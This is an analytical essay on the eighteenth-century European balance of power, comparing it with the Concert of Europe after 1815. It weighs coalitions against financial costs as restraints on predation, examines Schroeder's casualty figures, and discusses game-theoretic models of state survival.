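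In Dull's account, France fought to weaken Austria and never meant to keep its conquests in the Netherlands, which makes returning them look less generous. It largely achieved its aim, since Austria lost both Silesia and Parma. The French also demolished the main fortresses before they left, so Austria recovered a province it could not easily defend.

Louis may still have chosen to be moderate. Swann (2020), in *Roi de guerre ou Roi de paix?*, argues that the peace Louis offered reflected a desire to avoid repeating Louis XIV's errors, although France also lacked the strength to impose its own order on Europe. Neither prediction covers this motive, because a ruler who has learned from the past might stop before his enemies or creditors force him to.

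Few of the parties were happy. Maria Theresa resented the loss of Silesia and blamed Britain for negotiating without her. Sardinia had expected to receive Parma, and Spain had failed to recover Gibraltar and Minorca. Many British colonists were furious about Louisbourg, which New England militiamen had captured in 1745. Fighting between Britain and France resumed in North America in 1754, and the Seven Years' War began in Europe two years later.

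Sofka therefore has good reason to call the treaty a breathing space in Germany and the colonies. In Italy, however, Austria, Spain and Sardinia agreed in 1752 to respect one another's borders, and the peninsula had no major war until the 1790s. This peace probably lasted because the rulers of Austria and Spain could accept the Italian borders, and because Austria's alliance with France after 1756 removed a reason to fight over them. Cost explains it less well, since both powers found money to fight elsewhere in those years. Sofka says that every great power rejected the existing settlement at some point, but a power that wanted to overturn it in one region could still accept it in another.

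### The Bavarian crisis and the treaty of Teschen

The elector of Bavaria died without children at the end of 1777. Within days, Emperor Joseph II persuaded the heir, Charles Theodore, to recognise an old Habsburg claim to much of Lower Bavaria, and Austrian troops moved in. Joseph also hoped to trade the Austrian Netherlands for the rest of Bavaria. Success would have made Austria much stronger in Germany.

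Frederick II, allied with Saxony, invaded Bohemia in July 1778 to stop him. Frederick also wanted Austria to accept his claim to inherit Ansbach and Bayreuth, two principalities that belonged to another branch of his family. The armies spent the summer manoeuvring and stripping the countryside of food. They fought no major battle, but thousands of men died of disease.

Sofka attributes this caution to both sides' reluctance to sacrifice a large army so soon after the Seven Years' War. Maria Theresa's behaviour supports this explanation. She dreaded another long war with Prussia and sent an envoy to Frederick with peace proposals soon after the invasion, which infuriated Joseph. Joseph was more willing to continue, but Austria's ally France had just gone to war with Britain and refused to help him. In the autumn, Catherine II threatened to send troops to support Prussia.

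Under the treaty signed at Teschen in May 1779, Austria gave up nearly everything it had occupied and kept one small district on the river Inn. Frederick got his way over Ansbach and Bayreuth. Neither Austria nor Prussia was wholly satisfied, and Sofka quotes Schroeder's comment that the outcome "had nothing to do with the moderate aims of the belligerents". Both sides had asked for Catherine's help, and without fighting she gained a recognised say in German affairs as a mediator and guarantor of the treaty.

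The treaty held for the rest of the period, but Joseph still wanted Bavaria. He tried again in 1785 to exchange the Netherlands for it, and dropped the plan after Frederick organised a league of German princes against it. Austria still wanted the exchange in 1793, when Russia and Prussia promised to support it. Austria's ambition therefore lasted at least fifteen years, as the cost explanation predicts, but in 1785 opposition from other rulers stopped Joseph before anyone had fought a campaign or exhausted their finances.

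### Ambition and the means to pursue it

Sofka argues that eighteenth-century politics looks moderate mainly because rulers wanted far more than they could pay for. He compares them to poker players who bet more than they have. In France, for example, the tax system protected nobles and clergy. Soldiers fought for pay, and warships were expensive. Governments were also slow to develop the administration needed to supply armies through a long war. So wars were frequent but fairly short, and they settled little.

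Britain was the exception, because it could borrow on a scale its rivals could not match. Sofka takes his figures from the historian Nancy Koehn, who writes that Britain and France were at war for 36 of the 94 years between 1689 and 1793. She probably meant 1783, since 1793 is 104 years after 1689 and the earlier date still includes the five wars she counts. By Koehn's figures, military costs took up 67 per cent of British public spending in an average war year, and between 75 and 85 per cent with debt payments included.

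Britain's national debt was about £76 million in 1748, £133 million in 1763 and £243 million in 1783. These figures make it hard to say when a state has run out of money. In 1718, when the debt was less than a fifth of its 1783 level, Robert Walpole warned Parliament that it was dangerously high. At each peace, ministers worried about a debt that their successors greatly exceeded in the next war. This worry may well have made them stop, but they had not reached a fixed limit.

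France had less room to borrow, but a lack of money did not reliably keep it at peace either. The finance minister Turgot gave Louis XVI a bleak account of the treasury, yet France still entered the American war in 1778. Sofka cites this to show how far ambition exceeded means, but it also weakens his explanation, because the government went to war knowing it could not afford to. The debt did eventually constrain France, however. Dull traces a financial decline that began with the borrowing of the 1740s, continued through two even more expensive wars, and by 1787 had left France close to bankruptcy and unable to conduct an effective foreign policy.

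Sofka also quotes the military historian Dennis Showalter, who thought that even the best armies of the period could not dominate their adversaries enough to carry out their diplomats' grand designs. But an army's ability to dominate its adversaries depends on their strength as well as its own. If Austria could not crush Prussia because Prussia also had a good army, then a rough equality of strength helped restrain Austria. That equality is a balance of power in the sense of a distribution, even if neither government wanted one.

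### Old aims with larger armies after 1792

Revolutionary France reformed its taxes and, from August 1793, conscripted men on a scale that no earlier French government had attempted. If its aims were the same as the old monarchy's but it conquered far more, a lack of means had probably held the monarchy back.

Sofka relies on two historians of the period for the claim that aims were continuous. Black thought that revolutionary emotion changed the tone of French policy more than its substance, and that after 1792–93 France pursued familiar aims "by greatly expanded means". T. C. W. Blanning observed that the pre-1756 alliances soon reappeared, with France and Spain on one side and Britain, Austria and sometimes Russia on the other.

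The return of old alliances shows who was fighting whom, but not what they hoped to win. French aims can be compared more directly in the Austrian Netherlands, which French armies occupied in the 1740s and again in the 1790s. Louis XV gave the territory back, while the French Republic annexed it in 1795. If Dull is right that Louis never intended to keep it, French aims changed. Sofka's argument holds only if Louis wanted the territory but lacked the means to keep it.

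France's larger armies also faced a weaker coalition, because Austria and Prussia were distracted by their quarrel over Poland and Prussia left the war in 1795. France's greater resources therefore can't explain all of the difference. We can reasonably conclude that mass conscription and better finances removed an important restraint, and that such restraint will weaken whenever war becomes easier to pay for. But coalitions still mattered, since the other great powers eventually combined to defeat Napoleon.

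### Telling coalitions and costs apart

A defender of the traditional account can reply that the fear of a hostile coalition is part of the worry about money, because a minister who asks whether the country can afford a war has to guess who will join the other side. In 1741 France expected to fight an isolated Austria under an inexperienced ruler. It ended up also fighting Britain, the Dutch and Sardinia, which is one reason the war cost a billion livres. The coalition had therefore helped to empty the French treasury by 1748, when France stopped fighting for lack of money.

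This reply is good, but it claims too much if it counts every expense of war as evidence for the balance. Any state will normally defend itself, and its resistance will put the attacker to some expense. The balance is at work only when states not under attack themselves join the resistance or threaten to. Britain and France did so against Spain in 1718, as did Britain and the Dutch for Austria in the 1740s. Prussia did so in 1778, after Charles Theodore had already agreed to give up the disputed land. All of them had their own interests at stake, but the traditional account has never required governments to be selfless.

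Balance-of-power theory also does not require rulers to be content. Sofka shows that rulers kept their ambitions after a settlement, and concludes that the balance did not restrain them. But he has shown only that they lacked self-restraint. Gulick's version of the theory assumes that some states will want to expand, since otherwise nobody would need coalitions. An ambitious ruler who waits because he expects resistance is behaving as Gulick's theory predicts.

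Spain comes closest to letting us separate the two explanations, because Philip V wanted much the same things in 1718 and 1733 but faced a different coalition. In 1718 he tried to recover Sicily, hoping to go on to Naples, and Britain, France and Austria forced him to give up. In 1733 he attacked Austria's Italian lands again. This time France and Sardinia were on his side, and Black notes that Britain did not honour its treaty commitment to help Austria. Spanish armies conquered both Naples and Sicily, and Don Carlos became their king.

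Spain is the clearest case for the balance explanation, followed by Joseph's retreat over Bavaria in 1785. The evidence from the crisis of 1778–79 is mixed, because Maria Theresa wanted peace before Russia threatened to intervene, while Joseph gave way only later. For 1748, we can't tell from the evidence whether coalitions or costs ended the war. Both sides were short of money, and both had reason to doubt their allies or fear new enemies. We would need to know whether French ministers would have kept fighting if they had had more money.

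Spain's success in 1733 also shows how unreliable this restraint was. Philip accepted the terms of 1720, waited thirteen years, and took Naples and Sicily when the powers that had stopped him no longer agreed to do so.

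## The eighteenth century compared with the order after 1815

The powers that made Philip V give up Sicily in 1720 had no settled way of acting together, and by 1733 they no longer did. Schroeder argues that the great powers found one in 1813–15, and that Europe then became much more peaceful. His case against the eighteenth century relies heavily on this comparison. If the later order was peaceful, the existence of several strong states with no common government cannot by itself explain the earlier predation.

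Europe had the same five great powers before and after 1815, with no authority above them, and Schroeder doubts that statesmen wanted peace much more in the later period. He attributes the greater stability after 1815 to changes in rules and institutions. But the comparison is convincing only if nothing else that changed around 1815 can explain that stability, and much else did change, including which states were strongest and how many weak ones were left to attack.

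### Counting the dead

Schroeder took his casualty figures from the political scientist Jack Levy, whose *War in the Modern Great Power System* (1983) lists the wars of the great powers since 1495. The figures are 1,858,000 battlefield deaths for 1715–92 and 635,000 for 1815–1914. That averages about 24,100 deaths a year over the 77 years of the first period and 6,400 a year over the 99 years of the second, a ratio of 3.8 to 1. Because Europe's population nearly doubled between the two centuries, the ratio is almost twice as high relative to population. Schroeder puts it at between 7 and 8 to 1.

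Each period stops just before a very large war. Schroeder thinks the wars of 1792–1815 belong historically to the eighteenth century, but he left them out because critics would otherwise have asked him to count the First World War against the nineteenth. Leaving out both conflicts has a large effect on the result, though it seems even-handed. Levy's list has roughly 2.5 million deaths for 1792–1815 and 7.7 million for the First World War. The table uses Levy's totals and assumes that population doubled.

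| Periods compared | Deaths per year, earlier period | Deaths per year, later period | Ratio | Ratio relative to population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1715–92 and 1815–1914 | 24,100 | 6,400 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| The same, without the deadliest war in each | 11,200 | 4,200 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 1715–1815 and 1815–1918 | 43,900 | 81,300 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

With the final wars included, the later period was almost twice as deadly per year as the earlier one, but about equally deadly relative to population.

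Whether to include these wars depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how Europeans fared while governments kept to the rules of 1815 can reasonably stop in 1914 or earlier. Someone who asks whether a system was stable needs to know how it ended. Schroeder describes the revolutionary and Napoleonic wars as the climax of a process that began much earlier, so he treats them as evidence against the eighteenth-century system, although he leaves them out of his calculation. He could answer that the rules of 1815 had largely lapsed by 1914, and he says that the treaty guarantees survived only "after a fashion" until about 1900. This makes the First World War weaker evidence against the rules, but it also means that they did not last.

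Schroeder denies that one war or one phase produced the gap. He divides each century into a calm start, an upheaval (1740–63 and 1853–71) and a calmer end, and finds roughly the same ratio between matching phases. Yet Levy attributes 992,000 of the deaths in the earlier period, more than half, to the Seven Years' War. Without the worst war of each period, the gap is narrower but still wide (second row of the table).

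Levy's figures also cover only soldiers of the great powers, so they leave out the Ottoman dead in every war of both periods. The Correlates of War project, whose list of wars between states begins in 1816, counts deaths on both sides. It lists about 264,000 deaths in the Crimean War, about 285,000 in the Russo-Turkish War of 1877–78 and about 200,000 in the Franco-Prussian War. The deaths in those three wars together exceed Schroeder's total for the whole century. A new ratio would need a similar count for the eighteenth century, which would add Ottoman and Polish deaths to that century's total.

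The dates of wars are more reliable than the body counts, and they show that great-power war was plainly less frequent in the nineteenth century. Schroeder points out in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914* that the European great powers fought no wars with each other from 1815 to 1854 or from 1871 to 1914, gaps of 39 and 43 years. Between 1713 and 1792, the longest such gap among the same five states was about nineteen years, from the peace of 1714 to the War of the Polish Succession in 1733.

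### Which states survived

The great powers survived in both periods, but they were safer after 1815. All five powers of 1763 still existed in 1792, and all five of 1815 still existed in 1914, although Prussia had by then become the core of a German empire. Earlier, though, Austria in 1740 and Prussia in 1756 had faced coalitions that meant to break them up. Schroeder finds nothing comparable between 1815 and 1848, and he notes that even the victors of 1859–71 did not try to eliminate the great powers they had beaten.

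More established small states disappeared between 1859 and 1870 than between 1715 and 1792. Sardinia-Piedmont absorbed Tuscany, Parma, Modena, Naples and the Papal States, and in 1866 Prussia annexed Hanover, Hesse-Cassel, Nassau and Frankfurt. The earlier period also had large territorial losses, as Poland lost a third of its land and Russia annexed the Crimea. Still, a historian who compared the loss of small states over the same years used to compare battle deaths could conclude that the nineteenth century was more dangerous for them.

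Schroeder limits his claim about small states to the years between 1815 and 1848, when he writes that they were safer from conquest or annexation by a great power than ever before or since. The main exception was the Free City of Cracow, which Austria annexed in 1846. National feeling helped to bring about the later unifications of Italy and Germany, so they were not simply land grabs. But Schroeder describes Cavour and Bismarck, the ministers who led Sardinia-Piedmont and Prussia, as in many respects eighteenth-century politicians who continued the old expansion of the dynasties they served. By that description, the rules of 1815 discouraged predation for a generation or two without ending it.

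Small states may also have been safer after 1815 because the weakest had already gone. Between 1803 and 1806 the larger German states annexed the church territories, most of the free cities and the lands of many petty princes. The peacemakers did not restore these, or Venice, Genoa or an independent Poland. Several hundred German territories had become 39. A count of states lost after 1815 therefore leaves out the easiest targets. The peacemakers also took land from some of the surviving states, as eighteenth-century powers had done. Prussia wanted all of Saxony and received about half, with fewer than half of its people.

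### The settlement and the Concert

Schroeder attributes the peace to three changes. The best known is the treaty system. Between 1813 and 1815, the coalition against Napoleon worked out borders that every great power, including France, could tolerate. It set out these borders in a series of linked treaties and backed them with an alliance, which France soon joined. Under the Concert of Europe, the five powers settled major questions jointly, often in conference. They claimed equal status and protection for their own vital interests. In return, they were supposed to respect treaties, take part in joint decisions and stay out of other states' internal affairs, though they often ignored this last duty.

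Eighteenth-century powers also gave guarantees, but those that had already received concessions from Charles VI in return lost little by breaking theirs. After 1815, each power's gains depended on the same treaties as everyone else's. A government that broke one part of the settlement gave the others a reason to question its right to the territory it held.

Schroeder goes through the crises of the next decades to show how the Concert worked:

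- 1820–22: Three conferences led to Austria suppressing revolutions in Italy and France suppressing one in Spain.
- 1821–29: The Greeks rebelled against the Ottomans. Diplomacy helped to delay a Russo-Turkish war until 1828. Russia won that war but left the sultan on his throne, and Greece became independent.
- 1830–39: The Belgians broke away from the Dutch kingdom. A conference in London recognised Belgium, and the powers jointly guaranteed it.
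- 1839–41: Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia protected the sultan against his vassal, the pasha of Egypt. They acted without France, which threatened war and then backed down.

Schroeder overstates his case when he says that the eighteenth century has no diplomatic achievements of this kind. In 1718–20 Britain and France drew up a settlement for Italy and imposed it on Spain and Austria, and the treaty of 1752 kept Italy at peace for forty years. But those arrangements covered one region and depended on a few governments remaining on good terms. The Belgian settlement, by contrast, survived a long Dutch refusal to accept it and several changes of government in Britain and France.

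The revolutions of 1848–50 provide better evidence. Metternich fell from power, fighting broke out across central and southern Europe, and wars in northern Italy and Schleswig-Holstein each involved a great power. Schroeder observes that by the end, no two great powers had fought each other and no international boundary had moved. After the emperor died in 1740, Prussia, Bavaria, Saxony and France had attacked the Austrian monarchy. In 1848 it was in far worse trouble, with revolts in Vienna, Hungary and Italy, but no great power tried to divide it. Russia sent troops to help Austria defeat the Hungarians in 1849 and asked for no land in return.

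### Colonies and the states in between

The second change separated colonial disputes from European ones. In the eighteenth century, fighting in America or India often spread to Europe, and European wars spread overseas. Walpole tried and failed to prevent this in 1739–40, as did the duke of Newcastle in 1754–56. In 1814–15 Britain refused to let the peace conference discuss maritime law and rejected Russian mediation in its war with the United States. Britain returned many colonies, but not in exchange for French concessions in Europe. The slave trade was the only overseas question that the powers discussed at Vienna.

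Schroeder thinks that other states put up with British naval supremacy after 1815 because Britain made it useful to them. The British navy cleared pirates from the Persian Gulf and the Red Sea, and Britain gradually opened its colonies to foreign trade. An obvious alternative explanation is that Britain had won. After Trafalgar, no other navy could compete with Britain's, so the Europeans had little to fight over at sea. Schroeder replies that British naval power had previously provoked resistance. Russia led leagues of neutral states against British practices in 1780 and 1800–01, and Napoleon tried to close the continent to British trade. After 1815 nobody proposed another such combination until the Boer War, when Russia suggested one and nothing came of it.

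This account is plausible for the later decades, and it fits Sofka's view that belief in a fixed amount of trade had made the Anglo-French struggle so bitter. But Britain did not repeal its Corn Laws until 1846 or its main Navigation Acts until 1849, more than thirty years into the peace. In the early years, British strength and France's lack of a fleet to challenge it must have mattered more.

Schroeder thinks the third change may have been the most important. The settlement created or strengthened a belt of intermediary states, which kept the great powers apart and gave them something to manage together. The powers guaranteed Switzerland's neutrality and its constitution, so that none of them could have an exclusive say there. Once Sweden had taken Norway from Denmark in 1814, Russia, Prussia and Britain were content to keep the Baltic open and left Scandinavia alone, though it had been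 a battleground for much of the previous century.

The German Confederation was the largest of these arrangements. It joined the remaining German states in a defensive league under Austria and Prussia, whose rivalry had devastated Germany since 1740. Neither power could control the Confederation alone or safely let the other control it. Prussia had wanted to divide Germany into two spheres, which would have put the rivals face to face. Instead they had to manage the smaller states jointly, and they avoided war with each other until 1866.

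Nobody planned the whole belt. Schroeder admits that statesmen at Vienna were mostly thinking about barriers against France, the balance of power and territorial claims, and says they aimed for two parts of it and achieved six or seven. Some of the institutions he values most therefore came out of balance-of-power thinking, which makes it harder to say that the statesmen had abandoned it. Poland also remains an awkward exception. Russia, Prussia and Austria partitioned it again in 1815, and Russian territory now reached deep into central Europe. Schroeder argues, perhaps rightly, that an independent Poland would have been a Russian satellite, but the three powers still kept what they had gained from the eighteenth century's worst act of predation.

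### Balancing a rival or grouping it

Schroeder also thinks that the powers restrained one another in a new way. He says they normally used "grouping" rather than balancing against a rival. The other powers brought a state into a joint undertaking and used treaties and group pressure to hold it to the rules. When Britain feared that Russia would exploit the Greek revolt, it joined Russia in intervening. As a partner, Britain had some influence over what Russia did, and Russia had a position in the Concert that it could lose.

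The crisis of 1840 shows how hard it can be to tell restraint under the Concert from deference to superior force. Four powers acted against France's wishes, and France prepared for war. Schroeder calls those preparations largely a bluff. He thinks the dispute was about who would lead the Concert, since France also wanted to protect the sultan, and he notes that Austria and Prussia helped France to retreat with honour. But the four powers were also overwhelmingly stronger than France, which would have backed down for that reason alone.

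In *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe*, Rendall (2006) examined this crisis and three others between 1814 and 1830. He concluded that the balance of power did much to restrain Russia, Prussia and especially France, but that all three also held back when they could have tried for more. His most detailed evidence comes from the Congress of Vienna. In the autumn of 1814 Russia wanted a Polish kingdom under the tsar, and Prussia wanted Saxony. On 3 January 1815 Britain, Austria and France formed a defensive alliance. Soon afterwards Prussia settled for part of Saxony, which looks like a textbook case of balancing.

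Schroeder had objected that Russia won its dispute over Poland, and that Prussia gave way because it could not fight without Russian help. Rendall accepts this and asks why Russia didn't go further. French delegates estimated that Austria and Russia each had about 300,000 troops, and Prussia half as many. Austria's finances were terrible, and Metternich admitted that if the Prussians stayed in Saxony, he could only refuse to recognise it. The duke of Wellington reported heavy desertion from the French army. The British prime minister did not think Poland worth a war, and many British troops were still in North America. Russia and Prussia therefore had a fair chance of winning a war late in 1814, but Tsar Alexander I looked for a compromise.

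Rendall's evidence poses problems for both sides. If he is right, a coalition did help to limit Prussia, so balancing had not disappeared by 1815. Yet Russia, the strongest state on the continent, declined a gamble that eighteenth-century rulers, as Sofka describes them, would probably have taken. Rendall attributes this to cautious leaders and moderate governments. In 1986 Schroeder had attributed the peace to the Vienna system and denied that statesmen's dispositions mattered much, but that system barely existed when Alexander held back.

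### The debates of 1992 and 1994

In a 1992 essay in the *American Historical Review*, published with three replies, Schroeder argued that the Vienna settlement did not rest on a balance of power. He wrote that the "essential power relations were hegemonic, not balanced" (quoted in Classics of Strategy). Britain and Russia were much stronger than Austria, Prussia and France, and much harder to invade. When Britain and Russia agreed, the other three could not have stopped them.

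The historian Enno Kraehe replied that this was still a balance of power, but a bipolar one, in which Britain and Russia checked each other. Schroeder had earlier written that after 1815 each saw the other as a potential rival to be managed "by ostensible friendship", which partly supports Kraehe. But Schroeder had also said that they were never enemies before 1853, and in several crises they worked together. If Britain had mainly been trying to check Russia in 1840, it would have had good reason to side with France, but it sided against France.

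Gruner (1992) denied that the great powers had set up a hegemony. He described a reformed balance of power with several poles, states of different sizes and built-in checks. On this view, the smaller states were part of the balance and not just managed by the great powers. The German Confederation fits his description well, as does the success of Bavaria and Württemberg in resisting the great powers between 1814 and 1816. Schroeder's own account of intermediary states contains much of the evidence Gruner needs, so their disagreement is partly about what to call the post-1815 order.

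In the third reply, the political scientist Robert Jervis emphasised that governments in the Concert deliberately managed the system, whereas a balance can arise among states that each think only of themselves. His position is closer to Schroeder's than the other two replies are. It also explains why the word "balance" caused so much trouble, since Kraehe and Gruner could use it for a distribution of strength that governments managed on purpose.

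Schroeder's statements about hegemony are hard to reconcile. In 1986 he wrote that Russia never dominated Europe after 1815, or even central Europe. He later called the system a "dual hegemony", with Britain leading in the west and Russia in the east. He describes this leadership as usually latent and says it left the weaker powers their own spheres of influence, which reduces the contradiction. Even so, if two regional leaders count as dominant states, the post-1815 order he prefers does worse than the eighteenth century on one of the four tests of stability, the absence of a dominant state.

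Two years later the *International History Review* held a second debate, on *The Transformation of European Politics*. Hamish Scott and Charles Ingrao wrote as historians of the eighteenth century, T. C. W. Blanning discussed the Concert, and Levy examined the theory behind the book. Kronenbitter, citing both debates, reports that the sharp contrast between the two centuries remains disputed. He also finds it arbitrary that Schroeder calls the good order "equilibrium" and the bad one "balance of power", because people at the time did not distinguish the terms that way.

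Schroeder defended the distinction in his reply. He used "political equilibrium" to mean an order that gave states recognised rights, status and security as well as a share of strength. Historians may use a term that their subjects did not, provided they apply it consistently, but Schroeder does not always do so. He sets aside the balance language used at Vienna because the results were different, yet he takes similar language in the eighteenth century as a sign of the rules that rulers followed. Gentz's remark that the Congress met to divide the spoils would also fit the first partition of Poland in 1772.

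The American historian Marc Trachtenberg made a related criticism, arguing that balancing restrained Russia in the 1830s, the middle of the period in which Schroeder thinks other methods prevailed. In 1833 Russian forces came to the sultan's aid, and Russia obtained a treaty that seemed to make it his protector. Britain and France objected strongly, and by the end of the decade Russia had agreed to share that role. A balance theorist would credit British and French opposition for the change. Schroeder thinks Russia already preferred a weak Ottoman neighbour to a partition, and that the Concert offered it a respectable way to cooperate. Both accounts fit what Russia did, and historians could decide between them only by using Russian papers written before it changed course.

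Trachtenberg also pointed out that Schroeder had praised balance-of-power policies in his earlier work. This suggests that Schroeder had once seen much of what he later called equilibrium as a well-run balance of power, though changing his mind does not make his later view wrong.

### Exhaustion, or the strength of Britain and Russia

Schroeder argues that exhaustion alone does not explain the peace after 1815, though Europe had been at war for most of a generation and governments may have been too tired and poor to fight. He says earlier wars had been almost as costly relative to population and wealth, and that the Thirty Years' War was probably worse. Statesmen had also longed for a durable peace after 1648, 1713 and 1763. James Stanhope and Fleury worked hard for one but achieved much less than the peacemakers of 1815.

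Schroeder's own division of each century into phases gives the exhaustion theory some support. Both centuries began with a long calm followed by an upheaval, as one would expect if governments fight less while they remember a great war. But exhaustion doesn't explain why the second calm was so much deeper. Spain invaded Sardinia four years after the peace of Utrecht, although it had just been through more than a decade of war on its own soil. By 1848 few of the men in power had fought Napoleon as adults, yet the great powers still avoided war with one another.

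Jervis offered a subtler version in *From Balance to Concert* (1985). He argued that concerts form only after a large war against a state that threatened to dominate everyone. After such a war, the winners are used to working together, still fear the loser, and have seen how destructive war can be. This explains why no concert followed the war between two rival coalitions that ended in 1763. It explains less well why none formed after 1713, when a broad coalition had just fought Louis XIV. But Britain deserted its allies to make that peace, whereas the coalition of 1814 held together until it had won.

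The strength of Britain and Russia is a more serious rival explanation. Both had gained a great deal by 1815, both were hard to attack, and neither wanted another general war. If the two strongest states are satisfied, the rest may keep the peace whatever rules they profess. The new rules and the new distribution of strength arrived together, so comparing the periods before and after 1815 cannot show how much each contributed.

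The Crimean War comes closest to testing whether the joint dominance of Britain and Russia kept the peace in Europe, because it put them on opposite sides. If it had, the war should have spread when they fought. Britain and France did everything they could to bring in Austria, Prussia and the German Confederation, but only Sardinia-Piedmont joined, with what was almost a hired contingent. Palmerston wanted to strip Russia of much of its territory but could not persuade his own cabinet, and France, with Austrian help, got Britain to make peace sooner than it wished.

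Austria and Prussia had selfish reasons to stay out of the Crimean War, since they would have done much of the fighting against Russia. But in the previous century, selfish states had often joined wars for a share of the gains. In 1775 Austria had used a Russo-Turkish war to take Bukovina from the Ottomans, and nobody had made it leave. In 1854 it sent troops into the neighbouring principalities of Moldavia and Wallachia, but withdrew them by 1857. The other powers would have objected if it had stayed.

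## What formal models and simulated games show

Schroeder, Sofka and Teschke each trace eighteenth-century predation to something particular to the period, whether its customs, its rulers' ambitions or its economy. But states that balance against one another might prey on the weak in any period. Historians cannot test this by rerunning the century with different rulers, but game theorists can write down what imaginary states want and are able to do, then work out how they would behave. The results follow from the assumptions, so they help only as far as those assumptions resemble real politics.

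### States with divisible resources

Political scientists published two closely related models of the balance of power in the 1980s. Wagner set out one in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986), and Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose developed the other in work published between 1986 and 1989.

In both models, several states hold resources that they can divide into any amounts. A state's resources determine its strength in war. In the simplest version, the total is fixed, and any coalition with more than half of it can defeat the other states and take their resources. Each state wants as many resources as it can get, but refuses any gain that would lead to its own destruction. Nobody enforces agreements, so allies can change sides at any time.

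Ordeshook, Niou and Rose distinguish two kinds of stability in their 1989 book. A system has "system stability" when no state risks losing its sovereignty. It has "resource stability" when shares of wealth and power change only because some economies do better than others. A system can therefore keep all its members while they constantly take land from one another. The five great powers all survived from 1713 to 1792, but Silesia, Naples and Lorraine changed hands.

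Wagner found that systems of two, three, four or five states can all be stable in the first sense, and that conflict of interest makes them more so. When two states attack a third, each has to watch the other, because whichever ends up with more than half of all resources can destroy its partner next. A state that foresees this will stop fighting or change sides, which saves the victim. Wagner suggests the American and Soviet quarrel over the division of Germany as a possible example. In his model, a fixed stock of resources helps to keep states alive because each must stop its friends from growing too much, whereas Sofka blamed the belief in a fixed stock of trade for the bitterness between Britain and France.

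For the same reason, Wagner concluded that states may be less safe if they become better at making binding agreements. Two attackers who could bind themselves to an exact division of their victim would not need to fear each other. William Riker had earlier used a branch of game theory that assumes coalition members can enforce their bargains, and Wagner thought this assumption was the flaw in Riker's argument. The partitioning powers of 1772 agreed on equal gains in advance and settled their frontiers in writing, which made it easier for each to let the others take Polish land, even though no court could enforce their treaties.

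Wagner also found that, in one sense, three is the most stable number of states. If two of them destroyed the third, the survivors would be safe from each other only if each ended up with exactly half. With four or five states, strong states can remove a weak one and still have enough rivals left to check whichever state gains most.

### Which states the arithmetic protects

In a system of four states with 100, 100, 95 and 5 units, a coalition needs more than 150 of the 300 units to win. Any two of the three larger states have enough. The smallest state can't turn a losing coalition into a winning one, since it and one larger state have at most 105 units, so no other state loses a useful ally if it disappears. The other three can divide its five units, and each will still have less than half of the total.

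This can happen even when the smallest state is nearly as strong as the others. A fourth state with 99 units would be just as useless beside three with 100 each. The total would be 399, so two of the larger states would win with 200, while a larger state and the smallest would lose with 199.

A weak state can be safer when the stronger states are unequal. Suppose the four states have 120, 80, 60 and 40 units, which again add up to 300. The largest state now needs only one partner, and even the smallest is enough, because together they have 160 units, more than half the total. The two middle states have only 140 between them, so they also need the smallest state to beat the largest, and both sides have a reason to keep it alive.

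The models suggest that rough equality among Russia, Prussia and Austria did not protect Poland. Poland's army was too small to make much difference in a war between them, so none of them would have lost a useful ally by agreeing to the partition of 1772. If the models are right, Poland would have been safer with an army strong enough that its neighbours competed for its support.

The same arithmetic counts against the argument that states had to be compensated for every gain by a rival in order to survive. In the earlier invented example, three states had 100 units each and their neighbour D had 40. Suppose A took all of D's units and gave B and C nothing. A would then have 140 out of 340, which is less than half, and B and C could still defeat it together. They might want compensation because they like land or don't trust their estimate of A's strength, but they would not need it to survive.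 This fits better with Schroeder's view that compensation was a custom, which statesmen could in principle have dropped.

The models largely fail to explain why most of the several hundred German territories still existed in 1792. Hardly any of them could have decided a war between great powers, so the models imply that stronger states should have divided them long before then. Imperial law protected some of them, and for others the trouble of conquest probably outweighed the gain.

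### Survival by concession

A state that can decide a contest may still have to give something up to stay safe. For example, if X has 120 units, Y has 100 and Z has 80, then Y and Z can combine their 180 units to defeat X and divide its territory. Neither will let the other finish with more than half of the 300 units, so each can hope for at most 150.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 120 | 100 | 80 |
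| If Y and Z destroy X and end up equal | 0 | 150 | 150 |
| If X cedes 50 units to Y | 70 | 150 | 80 |

X can give Y 50 units before the attack begins. Y then has the 150 it could have gained by fighting, so it has no reason to attack. X and Z also have 150 between them, so neither side can defeat the other if X and Z stand together. Z won't help Y attack X again, because any further gain would give Y more than half of all resources and leave Z unable to resist it. X survives but loses more than two-fifths of its resources. It could instead have given Z 70 units to prevent the attack, but it loses less by giving 50 to Y, which is already closer to half.

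Robert Powell and Niou each pointed this move out to Wagner, whose own game had not allowed voluntary transfers. In that game, a victim could only turn its forces against one attacker and leave itself open to the other, which would then absorb its resources until its ally switched sides. Wagner accepted that the victim would lose less by transferring resources at once, but only if the transfer went through before the other attacker, here Z, could respond. If Z can make a counter-offer first, X and Z will both prefer to combine against Y. The example therefore works only if X can hand over the land quickly, which would be difficult with a real province full of garrisons and officials.

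Even states of exactly equal strength are not secure in their shares. If X, Y and Z had 100 units each, any two could threaten the third and make it cede 50. Wagner found that the more stable peaceful distributions are unequal. These results are closer to Vattel's view that a balance did not require equal strength than to the view of ministers who tried to work out equal shares.

Maria Theresa made a concession of this kind in 1742, when she ceded most of Silesia to Frederick II so that he would leave the war against her. The cession left Prussia with far less than half of Europe's strength. It let Austria concentrate on Bavaria and France, but Frederick attacked her again in 1744.

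These models support part of Schroeder's argument. No state in them is unusually greedy or dishonest, yet the strong extort land from one another and can remove any neighbour whose help nobody needs. The models also partly support the traditional account, because states that could tip a contest survive even though everyone would like their land. But because the models assume that every state wants more, they show only where greed is likely to lead. They can't show that balancing makes cautious governments greedy, which is an important part of Schroeder's argument.

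### What the models leave out

In *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, Niou and Ordeshook (1990) conclude from a later version of their model only that there is at least one possible world in which a balance of power ensures the sovereignty of all states. They compare that world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics.

In the simple version of the theory, wars use up no resources. If it took six units to conquer a state that had five, no one would attack it, which may explain why so many small German states lasted. The simple version also assumes that states know one another's strength exactly. Ministers could not have told a neighbour with 99 units from one with 100, although in the model that difference can decide whether the neighbour survives. In 1741 France badly misjudged how many allies Austria would find. The simple version also leaves out growth.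 Ordeshook, Niou and Rose added it elsewhere in their book, along with war costs, geography and preventive war (an attack on a rival that is expected to become stronger).

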